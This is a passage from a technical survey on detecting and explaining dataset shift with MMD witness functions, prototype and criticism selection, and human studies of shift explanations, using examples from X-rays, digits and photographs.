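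Ranking by difference has a weakness that ranking by ratio lacks: it depends on how inputs are grouped into kinds. If someone divided the bedside films into 20 equally common kinds, each would grow by only 0.005, and the reversed films would rank first by difference as well as by ratio. The ratio for each of the 20 kinds would still be 1.25. Anyone who ranks by difference therefore has to decide how alike two inputs must be to count as the same kind.

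### Maximum mean discrepancy and its witness function

With images there are no ready-made kinds to count, so the usual method measures similarity with a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) of two inputs. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2h²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width h sets how quickly it falls.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which the first section introduced as a popular distance between two batches, is the answer to an optimisation problem. Among all functions f that are smooth enough by the kernel's standard, find the one whose average over the target data most exceeds its average over the source data:

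MMD(p, q) = max over f of { average of f under q − average of f under p }.

("Smooth enough" means that f belongs to the space of functions generated by the kernel and has a norm of at most 1 there.) The function that achieves this maximum is the *witness function*. Apart from a constant factor, it is

w(x) = E_{y∼q}[k(x, y)] − E_{y∼p}[k(x, y)],

the average similarity of x to the target data minus its average similarity to the source data. The average of w over the target data minus its average over the source data is the squared MMD. Some papers subtract the other way round, as *Deep Manifold Traversal* (2015) does, which only reverses the ranking.

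Given n target inputs y₁, …, yₙ and m source inputs x₁, …, xₘ, the estimate is

ŵ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ k(x, yⱼ) − (1/m) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Each of these averages is, up to a constant, a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every data point and adds them up. The empirical witness is therefore the difference between two estimated densities. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, made this the basis of a method for finding where two samples differ. The witness estimates q − p after smoothing by the kernel and not, as Cheng, Cloninger and Coifman (2017) point out in *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels*, q − p itself.

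Dorigo shows that ranking inputs by the witness is equivalent to ranking them by their average contribution to the measured discrepancy. Suppose an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is computed from known source data and a random batch of m target inputs. Replacing one member of the batch with x changes the estimate by (2/m)(w(x) − w̄) on average, where w̄ is the mean of the witness over the target data. In a trial on a standard set of collider data, Dorigo scored events by brute force, using five million random batches of 1,000 events. These scores had a correlation of 0.9993 with those from the direct formula. When p = q, the true witness is zero everywhere, even for an extreme outlier.

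### What the kernel width changes

The earlier example, in which brightness readings shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), shows how much the witness depends on h. Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel keeps each distribution normal with the same mean but raises its variance to 1 + h², and the witness is proportional to the difference between the smoothed densities. With a very narrow kernel, the witness peaks at x = 1.54, a common reading at the new hospital. The reading of 4.4, which ranks near the top of a large batch by density ratio, scores less than 1% of that peak.

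With h = 1 the peak moves to 1.94, and with h = 3 it moves to about 3.7, a value that only 0.4% of target readings exceed. As h grows without limit, the witness becomes a straight line and the brightest film always ranks first, as it does with the ratio. A very wide kernel compares little more than the averages of the two data sets.

A wide kernel can also rank a novelty wrongly. Suppose the kernel gives a reversed film a similarity of 0.5 to upright films and 0 to bedside films. The reversed film's witness value is then 0.0099 − 0.5 × 0.11, or about −0.045. Reversed films are 100 times as common at the new hospital, but they would rank among the films that are less common there, because the kernel scores them as similar to upright films, whose share fell by 0.11.

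Very narrow kernels fail because they leave too few neighbours to average over. Cheng and colleagues compare the kernel to the bins of a histogram, where a bin that is too small is usually empty, so its count is mostly noise. In the extreme case, with 100 films from each hospital and no two films counted as similar, every target film scores 0.01 and every source film −0.01, entirely because of each film's similarity to itself. Dorigo recommends leaving an input out of the averages when scoring it, which removes this bias but not the noise from having few neighbours.

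### Why images need fewer dimensions

Even a small digit image has 784 pixels, and two images of the same digit may differ in most of them. A narrow kernel therefore covers almost no neighbouring images, while a wide one smooths away the differences between images. Lloyd and Ghahramani warn that density estimates in so many dimensions vary too much to interpret, and Seth, Murray and Williams (2017) note the same problem in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*.

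Lloyd and Ghahramani's remedy is principal component analysis, which replaces each input with its coordinates along the few directions in which the data vary most. They tried it on ten-dimensional artificial data with five clusters, one of which had heavier tails than a normal distribution. They fitted a model with five normal clusters, reduced the data and the model's samples to two dimensions, and ran the MMD test. The p-value was 0.05, and the witness clearly showed which cluster was badly fitted. When they allowed the model ten normal clusters, it fitted the heavy tails well enough that the test no longer found a difference.

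Two data sets may differ in directions other than those in which the data vary most, so the reduction can also hide a shift. Cheng and colleagues instead stretch the kernel along the directions in which nearby points spread out. Using two slightly separated arcs in a plane, they measured how far the shift moved the test statistic, relative to the statistic's combined standard deviations with and without the shift. The result was 0.49 with an ordinary Gaussian kernel and 0.90 with the stretched one.

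They also applied their method to bone-marrow samples from 316 healthy people and 43 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Each sample contained about 30,000 cells, with seven measurements per cell. Colouring each cell by its witness value showed which cells were more indicative of the disease. This is a far easier case than an X-ray because each cell has only seven measurements.

### Two outliers in the speed of light

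To criticize statistical models, Lloyd and Ghahramani compared samples from a fitted model with real data and used the witness to find where the model went wrong. In their convention, a peak of the witness marks something the model produces too often, and a trough marks something it produces too rarely.

Their first data set was Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements for determining the speed of light, two of which are far from the rest. They fitted a normal distribution to all 66 and drew 1,000 samples from it. The MMD test rejected the fit with a p-value below 0.001. The witness had a trough at the centre of the data and a peak on either side. The two outliers had widened the fitted curve, so the model put too little probability in the middle and too much around it.

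They then refitted the normal distribution without the two outliers, but tested it against all the data. The p-value rose to about 0.5, even though the new model explained the two outliers terribly. A density ratio of data to model would be enormous at those two points, but they were only 3% of the data and hardly affected the MMD. In Dorigo's analysis, the squared MMD of a contaminated sample grows with the square of the contaminated fraction, so a 3% group contributes only 0.0009 times what it would if it made up the whole sample.

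Lloyd and Ghahramani describe the discrepancies their test finds as "dense". They deny that overlooking outliers is a failure, because a test sensitive to every kind of difference would have little power to detect any of them. This is a fair defence of the test, but a reviewer who sees only the peaks and troughs cannot rule out that something rare has appeared.

### Mistaken identities and ghosts

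For images, Lloyd and Ghahramani studied neural networks that generate handwritten digits. They began with a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early generative network, trained on the MNIST digits. Its random samples looked like digits, and systematic faults were hard to spot by eye.

They had the network generate 3,000 images, specifying the digit for each. They then reduced the images to two dimensions and tested the generated images of each digit against real ones. All ten p-values were below 0.001. Next, they located the highest peaks of the witness and displayed the generated images closest to them. Among these, an image meant to be a 2 looked much like one meant to be a 3.

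A single network's errors might have come from an unlucky training run, so Lloyd and Ghahramani trained 1,500 networks from different random starting points and took one image from each. All the p-values were again below 0.001, and the images at the peaks included a 0 where the network should have drawn a 7 and a 5 where it should have drawn an 8. Because the MMD had been insensitive to the outliers in Newcomb's data, they concluded that these mistakes were consistent rather than rare.

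A deep belief network, which has more layers, got rid of the mistaken identities, with the possible exception of a very odd-looking 1. But the 2, 3, 7 and 8 at the peaks were "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out. The images at the troughs, which showed what the network produced too rarely, had no ghosting. Eight of the ten p-values were below 0.001. The other two were 0.010 for the digit 7 and 0.150 for the digit 4, so there was no clear evidence of a fault in the network's 4s.

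The contrast between peaks and troughs is persuasive evidence for the ghosting, because the same fault appeared in several digits at one end of the ranking and in none at the other. The evidence that the network consistently turns one digit into another is weaker. A peak in two dimensions shows that the network puts too many images in that region, but the image displayed is only the closest one in those two coordinates, and its neighbours may look quite different. One 0 among the 7s therefore doesn't show how many 7s came out as 0s, which would have to be counted.

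The conference's referees raised related doubts in the published reviews of *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*. One found the section on digits unclear, probably because nobody can plot the witness function for images. Another called the choice of kernel the crucial issue and the experiments preliminary. Lloyd and Ghahramani agreed that they should discuss the kernel more thoroughly.

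They also extended the method to regression and tested four ways of modelling 13 time series. For a series of solar measurements, the witness had a narrow trough where the data varied less than one of the models predicted. Here a person could plot the witness over the whole graph instead of relying on a few displayed images to represent it.

### From generated samples to shifted data

These experiments compared a model's samples with real data, but the witness formula also works for old and new data because it needs only two samples, however they were obtained. If source data replaces the model's samples and target data replaces the real digits, the extremes of the witness mark inputs that have become much more or much less common. MMD-critic, a method for choosing prototypes and criticisms, builds on the same function.

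Lloyd and Ghahramani could generate as many images as they liked, and they could test each digit separately because they had told the network which digit to draw. But a hospital has a fixed number of new films and usually no diagnoses, so it would have to compare all the films at once. The witness would then combine any change in the mix of patients with any change in how the films look.

### Learned witness functions

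A kernel chosen in advance may suit the shift badly, so later methods learn the witness from the data. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) learn the witness on half of the data and test on the rest, as with a domain classifier. They look for the function with the greatest signal-to-noise ratio, which is the gap between its averages over the two data sets divided by its standard deviation. Their test matched or beat earlier tests on artificial clusters and particle-physics data. Scoring only held-out inputs also prevents an input from raising its own score.

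The improvement in power comes with a change in the ranking. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, prove that the witness with the greatest signal-to-noise ratio is the domain classifier's probability. For equal samples, this is

q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) = 1/2 + (q(x) − p(x)) / (2(p(x) + q(x))).

As the right-hand side shows, the learned witness differs from the MMD witness in dividing the difference by how common such inputs are in the two data sets together. A rare kind of input adds little noise to the averages, so the test can give it a large weight. In the table of films, the learned witness gives C a score of 0.99 and B 0.56. An analyst who switches from an MMD witness to a learned one to gain power therefore also replaces common changes with rare novelties at the top of the list, although both functions are called witnesses.

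The method in *A Witness Two-Sample Test* connects the two rankings through a regularisation setting that penalises complicated functions. The learned witness becomes the ordinary MMD witness when the penalty is very strong, and approaches the classifier's ranking when the penalty is very weak and the kernel is suitable. At some setting in between, bedside films would overtake reversed ones in the ranking. The method chooses the setting for test power, regardless of which of the two a reviewer wanted to see.

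*AutoML Two-Sample Test* uses software that automatically tries many kinds of model, for five minutes by default. The paper repeats Rabanser and colleagues' simulated shifts in digits and small photographs. With 50 target images, automatic model selection raised the domain classifier's detection rate from 11% to 31%, and using the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers raised it to 38%. With 10,000 images, the detection rate rose from 67% to 87%.

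The choice of features still determined which shifts the test could find. When the learned witness was given only an ordinary classifier's output probabilities, it detected moderate pixel noise in 13% of trials with 10,000 images, compared with 83% when it was given the pixels. When the shift was missing zeros or missing photographs of one class, the output probabilities did better with small samples, at 77% compared with 50% for pixels with 100 images. Kübler and colleagues also show the highest- and lowest-scoring digits to interpret a shift, and they describe the highest-scoring ones as much more likely under one distribution than the other, which fits a ratio.

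More recent methods use the networks behind modern image generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, learn a witness from such a network on one part of the data and test it on the rest. They report particularly strong results at telling apart images from different sources. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) adds noise to each held-out input and compares how well two networks, one trained on each data set, remove it. This gives each input a single score, and computing it doesn't require knowing which data set the input came from. *Revealing irregularities through distributional discrepancies in latent space via Stein-witness estimation* (2026) ranks individual collision events by a learned witness, without fitting a separate model of the unknown signal.

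### Tests designed to be read

*Diagnostic tools for exploring differences in distributional properties between two samples* (Ćmiel and Ledwina, 2025) makes the difference between two samples easier to read when each input is a single number. It links a test to a plot of where the samples differ, with limits for how much variation to expect by chance. The plot covers the whole range of the data, so nobody has to choose which inputs to display.

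*Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) compares the outcomes that two treatments would produce. It evaluates the witness at a few chosen outcome values, so an analyst can read the size and direction of the difference at each. But the test can detect only differences visible at those values. For X-rays, the equivalent would be a few reference films, each with a number showing how much more or less common similar films have become.

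Neither approach shows what is different about a particular image. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) notes that earlier interpretable tests, including those based on classifiers, do not identify which features of an individual sample contribute most to the test statistic.

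## What makes an example typical

A reviewer who asks for a typical example may want an ordinary new input, an ordinary example of what changed, or an input that the change didn't affect. A shift score doesn't directly measure any of these, because it ranks the most distinctive inputs highest.

### Three meanings in one data set

Suppose again that each film has a single brightness reading, and that readings at the old hospital follow N(0,1). At the new hospital, 70% of the films come from the same kind of machine and follow the same distribution. The other 30% come from a new machine whose readings follow N(4,1). The density ratio is then

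q(x)/p(x) = 0.7 + 0.3 exp(4x − 8).

Which film an analyst should show depends on the meaning of "typical":

| What the reviewer wants | Brightness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the target data | 0 | The most common reading at the new hospital |
| Typical of the change | 4 | An ordinary reading from the new machine |
| Least changed | 2 | Equally common at both hospitals |

The film with the highest density ratio is different from the previous three. In a batch of 1,000 films from the new hospital, its reading would be about 6.8, which is extreme even for the new machine.

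"Least changed" can be misleading, because the inputs at the bottom of Rabanser and colleagues' ranking are the ones whose share of the data fell the most. In this example they would be films with readings below about 1, where the ratio is almost flat at 0.70. These films look the same as before, but their share has fallen by 30%. The true ratio varies so little among them that estimation error would decide which one came last. Films whose share has not changed have a ratio of 1, which puts them in the middle of the ranking.

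A film with a reading of 0 also represents the new hospital poorly, because it shows no sign of the new machine. Ten films, about seven with readings near 0 and three with readings near 4, could represent the hospital better.

### The most probable input

Defining the typical input as the most probable one, at the peak of the density, works well enough for a single brightness reading but fails badly when each input consists of many numbers.

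In a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, each input is a list of 1,000 independent draws from N(0,1). The density peaks at the origin, where every number is 0. An input's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance is therefore about 31.6, give or take 0.7. The density at the origin is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at an ordinary input, yet fewer than one input in a million falls within a distance of 28, because there is far more volume around a distance of 31.6 than near the origin.

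If the 1,000 numbers were measurements of a film, the origin would be a film that was average in every respect. Such a film would be very unusual, because an ordinary film would have about 45 measurements more than two standard deviations from the average, including two or three that were more than three standard deviations away.

Exemplars are real inputs, so nobody would display the origin, but ranking inputs by density still favours those closest to it. The highest-density draw out of 10,000 would lie about 29 from the origin and would be the blandest film in the batch. Real measurements are correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and weakens the effect, but images usually still have many effective dimensions.

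The peak also depends on the units. If the logarithm of brightness follows N(0,1), the most probable log-brightness is 0, which corresponds to a brightness of 1. But the most probable brightness is 0.37. The density ratio avoids this problem because a change of units multiplies p and q by the same factor.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A better approach is to choose several inputs that together resemble the whole data set. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines *prototypes* as representative inputs from a data set and *criticisms* as inputs that the prototypes represent badly. The best-known method for finding both is MMD-critic. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) developed it in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* because they thought prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated data set.

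MMD-critic chooses the prototypes to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them and the data. For a set S of m prototypes from n inputs, this is the same as maximising

J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term is large when the prototypes are similar to the data, and the second subtracts their similarity to one another. The method works as follows:

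1. Try each input as the only prototype, and keep the one with the largest J.
2. Add whichever remaining input gives the largest J together with those already chosen, and repeat until there are m prototypes.
3. At every other input, compute the witness function, here the input's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes.
4. Choose criticisms greedily to maximise the sum of the witness's absolute values plus a term that rewards diversity.

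For example, suppose the data are 0, 0.5, 1 and 9, the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²), and we choose one prototype.

| Point | Average similarity to the data | J as the only prototype | Witness once 0.5 is the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | (prototype) |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The prototype is 0.5, in the middle of the cluster, and the criticism is 9, far from the cluster. With only one prototype, the method picks the input with the highest average similarity to the data, which is effectively the peak of a smoothed density. Only a larger set of prototypes can represent how spread out the data is.

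MMD-critic chooses 9 as the criticism by a narrow margin, because the absolute value of the witness is 0.25 there and 0.24 at 0 and 1. The witness is negative at 0 and 1 because the single prototype represents all of the data, while its cluster contains only three quarters of the data. If the outer two points of the cluster were at 0.1 and 0.9, their witness value would be −0.257, and MMD-critic would choose one of them instead of 9. A reviewer who expected criticisms to be odd inputs would then see one almost identical to the prototype.

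One way to prevent this is to choose criticisms only where the witness is large and positive, as Williamson and Henderson do in work on comparing data sets. The other is to weight the prototypes. MMD-critic gives them all the same weight, while a later algorithm, ProtoDash, learns a non-negative weight for each, according to *SPOT* (2021), which presents another method for selecting prototypes. In the original example, the best weight for the prototype at 0.5 is 0.64, which brings the witness at 0 and 1 down to 0.04 and leaves it at 0.25 for the point at 9.

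A criticism may also be fairly common. When Kim and colleagues applied MMD-critic to photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, which they called "unusual, but potentially frequent".

Whether an input is a criticism depends on how many prototypes the analyst asks for. With two prototypes in the four-point example, the greedy search picks 9 second because it raises J to 0.39, compared with 0.29 for 0 or 1, so 9 becomes a prototype instead of a criticism. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) uses this dependence to choose images for people to label. A collection of ship photographs may contain many ferries and few kayaks, so a kayak is atypical at first. Once people have labelled some kayaks, other images become atypical, so the method rescores the remaining images every round. The paper also found that, late in a network's training, the images with the highest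 atypicality scores were mostly one-offs or outliers.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

Even a few hundred inputs form too many possible sets to check, so MMD-critic adds one prototype at a time. A classic theorem guarantees that such a search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of J if J is 0 for the empty set, never falls when an input is added, and is *submodular*. Submodular means that an input adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one.

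Slides on the paper by Jitkrittum (2017) and Szabó (2017), both under the paper's own title, give conditions on the kernel that are meant to ensure this. No similarity may be negative, and every input must have the same positive similarity K* to itself. That self-similarity must exceed the sum of the input's similarities to all the others. Finally, no two different inputs may have a similarity above

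K*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

With n = 4 the limit is 1/85 of K*, or about 0.012 in the example, but neighbouring points there have a similarity of 0.78. With 1,000 inputs the limit is about one billionth of K*. A narrow enough Gaussian kernel always meets the conditions, as Szabó notes, but only by treating every input as unlike every other. J is then almost exactly 2/n − 1/m for any set of m inputs, so it hardly matters which m inputs are chosen as prototypes.

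The conditions also don't seem to account for the first pick. If no two inputs are similar, J goes from 0 for the empty set to 2/n − 1 for a single prototype, which is negative whenever there are more than two inputs. This breaks the requirement that J never fall.

Greedy search can still work well where the theorem doesn't apply. In the four-point example, it finds the best single prototype and a pair with the highest possible J. Kim and colleagues' test on handwritten digits is better evidence for the method than the theorem's guarantee. They gave each new digit the label of its nearest prototype. The error rates were similar to or lower than those of two other selection methods, and fell especially fast as the first few prototypes were added.

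### Why a set differs from the top of a ranking

A ranking scores each input separately, so the top ten can be ten versions of the same thing. If a hospital X-rays one patient every morning for ten days, the ten images will have nearly the same shift score and could make up the whole top ten. In the four-point example, the two points with the highest average similarity to the data are 0.5 and one of its neighbours, whereas MMD-critic's two prototypes are 0.5 and 9.

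*RFX-Fuse* (2026) describes a simpler rule for avoiding duplicates, from Breiman and Cutler's work on random forests. To get the first prototype, the analyst finds the input with the most members of its own class among its k nearest neighbours. For the second, the analyst repeats the search but skips those neighbours. In the original version, the prototype is the median of each variable over the neighbours, so it may not match any real input. Medians also tend towards the centre, where ordinary inputs are rare when there are many variables. The formula in *RFX-Fuse* selects the real input instead.

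When MMD-critic chooses criticisms, the score it maximizes includes the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of similarities between them. For two criticisms with similarity s and a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs, this term is log(1 − s²), which is 0 if s = 0, −0.29 if s = 0.5 and −3.9 if s = 0.99. It is minus infinity for exact duplicates, so the method never picks both.

This penalty is large compared with the witness values. In the four-point example, the criticism contributes only 0.25, less than the penalty for a similarity of 0.5. When the witness values are small, the diversity term can largely determine which criticisms are chosen, and it favours isolated inputs over a common kind that the prototypes missed. Jitkrittum's slides end with a question about what happens without the term. The answer would show a reviewer how far the criticisms reflect gaps in the prototypes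 rather than just differences from one another.

Prototypes can also be chosen for training a classifier rather than for showing people what the data look like. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) selects inputs so that a classifier trained on them alone still performs well, and discards between about 79% and 97% of the data in its simulated examples. A small set can work well for training without representing the data fairly, because a classifier mostly needs inputs that show where one class ends and the next begins.

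### Characteristic samples of a change

MMD-critic represents a single data set, so its prototypes are typical of the target data but need not be typical of the change. Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, look for examples of a change over time. They start from an input's *identifiability*, which measures how clearly it reveals the period it came from. For two periods with equal samples, this is

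i(x) = 1 − H(x),

where H(x) is the entropy, in bits, of the probabilities that x came from each period. Identifiability is 0 for an input that is equally common in both periods and 1 for an input found in only one. By itself it would favour rare novelties, as the density ratio does, so they multiply it by the density of the pooled data:

C(x) = ½ (p(x) + q(x)) i(x).

A *characteristic sample* is an input at a local maximum of C. In the brightness example, C is highest near 4, the ordinary reading from the new machine, where C is about fifty times its value at 6.8. C also has a much lower peak near 0, because readings there have become less common.

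The formula is a compromise between ranking by ratio and ranking by difference. In the earlier table of films, reversed films score 0.0046 under C and bedside films score 0.0040, so neither ranks clearly higher.

To find characteristic samples in real data, Hinder and Hammer train a classifier to predict each input's period and compute i from its output. They then resample the data, selecting each input with probability proportional to i, and cluster the result. The real input nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a characteristic sample. In tests on artificial data, the estimates of i depended heavily on how much the periods overlapped, whichever type of classifier they used.

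The method then pairs each characteristic sample with a similar input from the other period, choosing all the pairs jointly to keep the total distance small. In a test with handwritten digits, 1s and 3s appeared only before the change, 7s and 8s only after it, and 4s throughout. The method selected 1s, 3s, 7s and 8s but no 4s, although a set of prototypes for the later data would need to include some. It tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s.

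The pairs make differences easier to see, but a reader can misinterpret them as showing 1s that turned into 7s, which didn't happen in this experiment. The method paired the digits because they look alike, and it would have found partners for the new digits even if they had looked nothing like the old ones.

A second test used electricity records from Australia, before and after a national market opened in May 1997. The pairs differed mainly in two features, demand in the state of Victoria and power transferred between states. But the older records had no values for these features, and the data set used a constant instead. At least part of the change was therefore a switch from placeholders to real measurements.

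### Comparing prototypes from two data sets

Comparing prototypes chosen separately for the source and target data is misleading, because the two sets can differ completely even when the distribution hasn't changed. In *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*, Williamson and Henderson (2020) drew two random sets of 250 photographs of female students from American school yearbooks of the 1990s, and chose weighted prototypes for each from the same pool of candidates. The two sets of prototypes had no photograph in common, although both samples came from the same population.

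They solve this by using the same exemplars for every data set and letting only the weights vary. A greedy search adds exemplars until the squared MMD between the weighted set and each data set is small enough. They tried this on two samples from the 1990s and two from the 2000s. Most exemplars had similar weights in both decades. Those whose weights rose in the 2000s tended to show straight hair, while those whose weights fell tended to show wavy hair and fringes. The weights differed more between decades than between samples from the same decade, which suggests that the change in hairstyles was not just sampling noise.

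Such weights can be used to identify examples that are typical in any of the three senses. An exemplar with a large weight in the target data is typical of that data. One whose weight has grown a lot is typical of the change, and one whose weight has stayed the same is among the least changed. Williamson and Henderson suggest looking for exemplars with a high ratio of new weight to old, but even a small increase can produce a high ratio if the old weight is close to zero.

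The shared exemplars need not come from the data set they represent. When Williamson and Henderson applied the method to twelve decades of photographs, the average date of each decade's exemplars shifted towards the 1940s and 1950s. A page headed "typical of the 2000s" could therefore include a much older photograph that looks similar. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) describes ProtoDash, which allows all the prototypes for one data set to come from another. An analyst could use it to describe a new hospital's films with familiar old ones, but a new kind of film would have no good match among them.

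Shared exemplars can also leave out rare new inputs. Williamson and Henderson stopped adding exemplars to the yearbook sets once the squared MMD fell to 0.01. If reversed films made up 1% of a hospital's data, exemplars that matched the other 99% perfectly would have a squared MMD of at most 0.0002, so the search would stop without including a reversed film. They recommend adding criticisms for the new data set to catch inputs that the shared exemplars represent badly.

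## Explaining a shift to a reviewer with examples

A reviewer may learn nothing from the examples, or learn something false, however the analyst picks them. An explanation has worked if the reviewer can then say what changed, in words that someone else could check, and can sort new inputs into source and target better than before.

Reviewers' ability to sort examples and their ability to describe the shift are both worth testing, because people can have either without the other. A radiologist might sort films well by a general impression that she cannot put into words. Or she might know exactly what changed and still sort badly because the two distributions overlap. A fair test therefore compares her sorting accuracy with the best possible score, which a good domain classifier's accuracy approximates, rather than with 100%. In the earlier example of the missing zeros, the best possible score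 was 52.4%.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports how well people can sort images by data set. Twenty volunteers studied images from three collections, then each assigned 100 new images to the collection they came from. They generally got between 40% and 60% right, where guessing would give 33.3%, and 15 of them called the task difficult. Some of the cues they mentioned were useful, such as the white backgrounds in one collection. Others, such as the presence of people, were useless because all three collections contain people. Both kinds of cue sound equally sensible as descriptions of a data set, and only sorting images shows which ones are useful.

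### From a page of sixes to a tested claim

In the MNIST case, the examples alone could explain only part of the shift. Rabanser and colleagues could tell where to look from the many sixes at the top of the ranking, but not what had happened to the sixes. They would also have seen many sixes there if sixes had only become more common. Nor could anyone detect a slight slant from a few individual digits, because handwriting varies much more than that from person to person.

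They saw the slant only in the second step, when they compared the average image of a 6 from each set. Averaging works for small, centered digits, but averaging most photographs would produce a blur.

The third step was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how a single number, here a pixel's value, is distributed in two samples. Rabanser and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the 784 pixels in a digit, so they required a p-value below 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. They got 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if they tested the sixes only because the sixes already looked suspicious, there are only ten digits to choose from, and the result would easily survive a threshold ten times stricter.

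The sixes in the two sets do differ, but the test doesn't measure slant. A tiny p-value for a pixel means that the pixel tends to be darker in one set, which could have many causes. To test the slant, somebody would have to measure the angle of each six and compare the two sets, ideally using digits other than the ones that suggested the idea. Rabanser and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to sort new sixes into the two sets. People would probably fail, because the difference is barely visible.

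### What people find in a gallery

The simplest format is a gallery of the most shifted inputs, often with the least shifted ones beside it. It shows only real inputs, and the reviewer may spot something nobody thought to measure, as Zech and colleagues did with the reversed films. But she has to work out what the images have in common, and she has to know whether the source data contain the same thing. A page of smiling faces is little evidence of a shift unless smiles were less common in the source data. Rabanser and colleagues report that their galleries were useful for characterising the shift in all their experiments, but that is their own impression, and they had created most of the shifts themselves.

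In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to identify shifts between source and target sets of celebrity photographs. The source set had 5,000 images and the target set had 10,000, of which 1,000 contained the shift. In one task, the shift consisted of glasses, smiles and neckties, and in the other it consisted of hats and facial hair. Each participant spent 10 to 20 minutes on each task, then listed up to five things that seemed to have changed.

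Unlike a plain gallery, the interface let participants click on a high-scoring image to see similar images from the source data on the left and from the target data on the right, arranged by shift score. Half the time they started from a ranked list, and half the time from clusters of similar images. The researchers also varied the features used to judge similarity. For some participants these came from a general-purpose image network, and for the others they came from a density-ratio model trained to separate the two data sets.

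| Change | Participants who found it, out of 60 | With the ranked list and density-ratio features, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hats | 58 | 15 |
| Smiles | 33 | 13 |
| Glasses | 26 | 7 |
| Facial hair | 15 | 6 |
| Neckties | 9 | 4 |

The ranked list with density-ratio features was the best combination overall, but its users found only 53% of the changes in the first task and 70% in the second. People also reported changes that had not happened. In the first task, users of the best interface made about 0.5 such mistakes each on average, while users of the other three made between 1.4 and 1.8. On average, more than half of the changes those users listed were wrong.

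The study had 15 people per interface, so it is better evidence of how hard the task is than of which interface to use. Olson and colleagues report 30 comparisons between conditions, six of them significant at the 5% level on one-sided tests, where chance alone would produce one or two. The clearest result is for smiles. With the ranked list, 13 of 15 people found them using the density-ratio features, compared with 6 of 15 using the general-purpose ones. All four interfaces showed source and target images side by side, so we can't tell from this study how much that contrast adds to a plain gallery.

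These shifts were also easy compared with most in real data. Neckties are familiar, yet 51 of the 60 participants missed them. A radiologist looking for a change in exposure or patient age would know her subject better, but the change would be less obvious.

Other studies with human reviewers are smaller. *DeepLens* (2023) had 24 programmers use an interactive tool to inspect shifted text, in tasks such as comparing IMDB film reviews with Yelp reviews. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) collected 240 answers to 12 tasks in which a simulated agent failed and people had to say which feature of the scene caused the failure. Its participants chose from a defined set of concepts, which makes the answers easy to mark but removes the main advantage of showing people real inputs, that they may notice something not on the list.

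### Matched pairs

Matched pairs, such as the 1s and 7s that Hinder and Hammer's method put together, save the reviewer from searching for a comparison. Hulkund, Fusi and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport*, choose such pairs by *optimal transport*, which matches all of one data set to all of the other at the lowest total cost. If d(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the dissimilarity between source input xᵢ and target input yⱼ, the method finds the weights πᵢⱼ that minimise

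Σᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) πᵢⱼ,

on the condition that the weights use up every input's share of its own data set. The reviewer sees pairs with a large weight, in order of d × π. Those at the top of the list are supposed to show where the shift is greatest, and those at the bottom where it is least.

In one trial, the source data were daytime photographs of ten kinds of object. The target data were also daytime photographs, except for the bicycles, which were shown at night. Optimal transport matched the night-time bicycles more closely to daytime motorcycles than to daytime bicycles. Hulkund and colleagues suggest that bicycles look darker at night, which makes them resemble motorcycles by day. This might be useful to know if a classifier started to confuse the two. But the pairs would be a poor way to explain the shift to someone who didn't already know the lighting had changed, since the two pictures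 in each pair also show different objects.

Like the pairs of digits, these pairs can suggest that one kind of input turned into another. This is unavoidable when only the mix of inputs has changed, because every input must be paired. In the earlier table of films, at least 11% of the films would be paired with one of a different kind.

Hulkund and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether the pairs lead to greater insight. They did not test the pairs on reviewers.

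### Transport maps

A few pairs may give the reviewer the wrong idea of the rule that connects them. Kulinski and Inouye try to state the rule itself. They define an explanation as a map T that moves each source input to a new position, so that the moved data resemble the target data. Out of a set of maps simple enough to understand, they look for the one that minimises

(average cost of moving x to T(x)) + λ × (remaining distance between the moved data and the target data),

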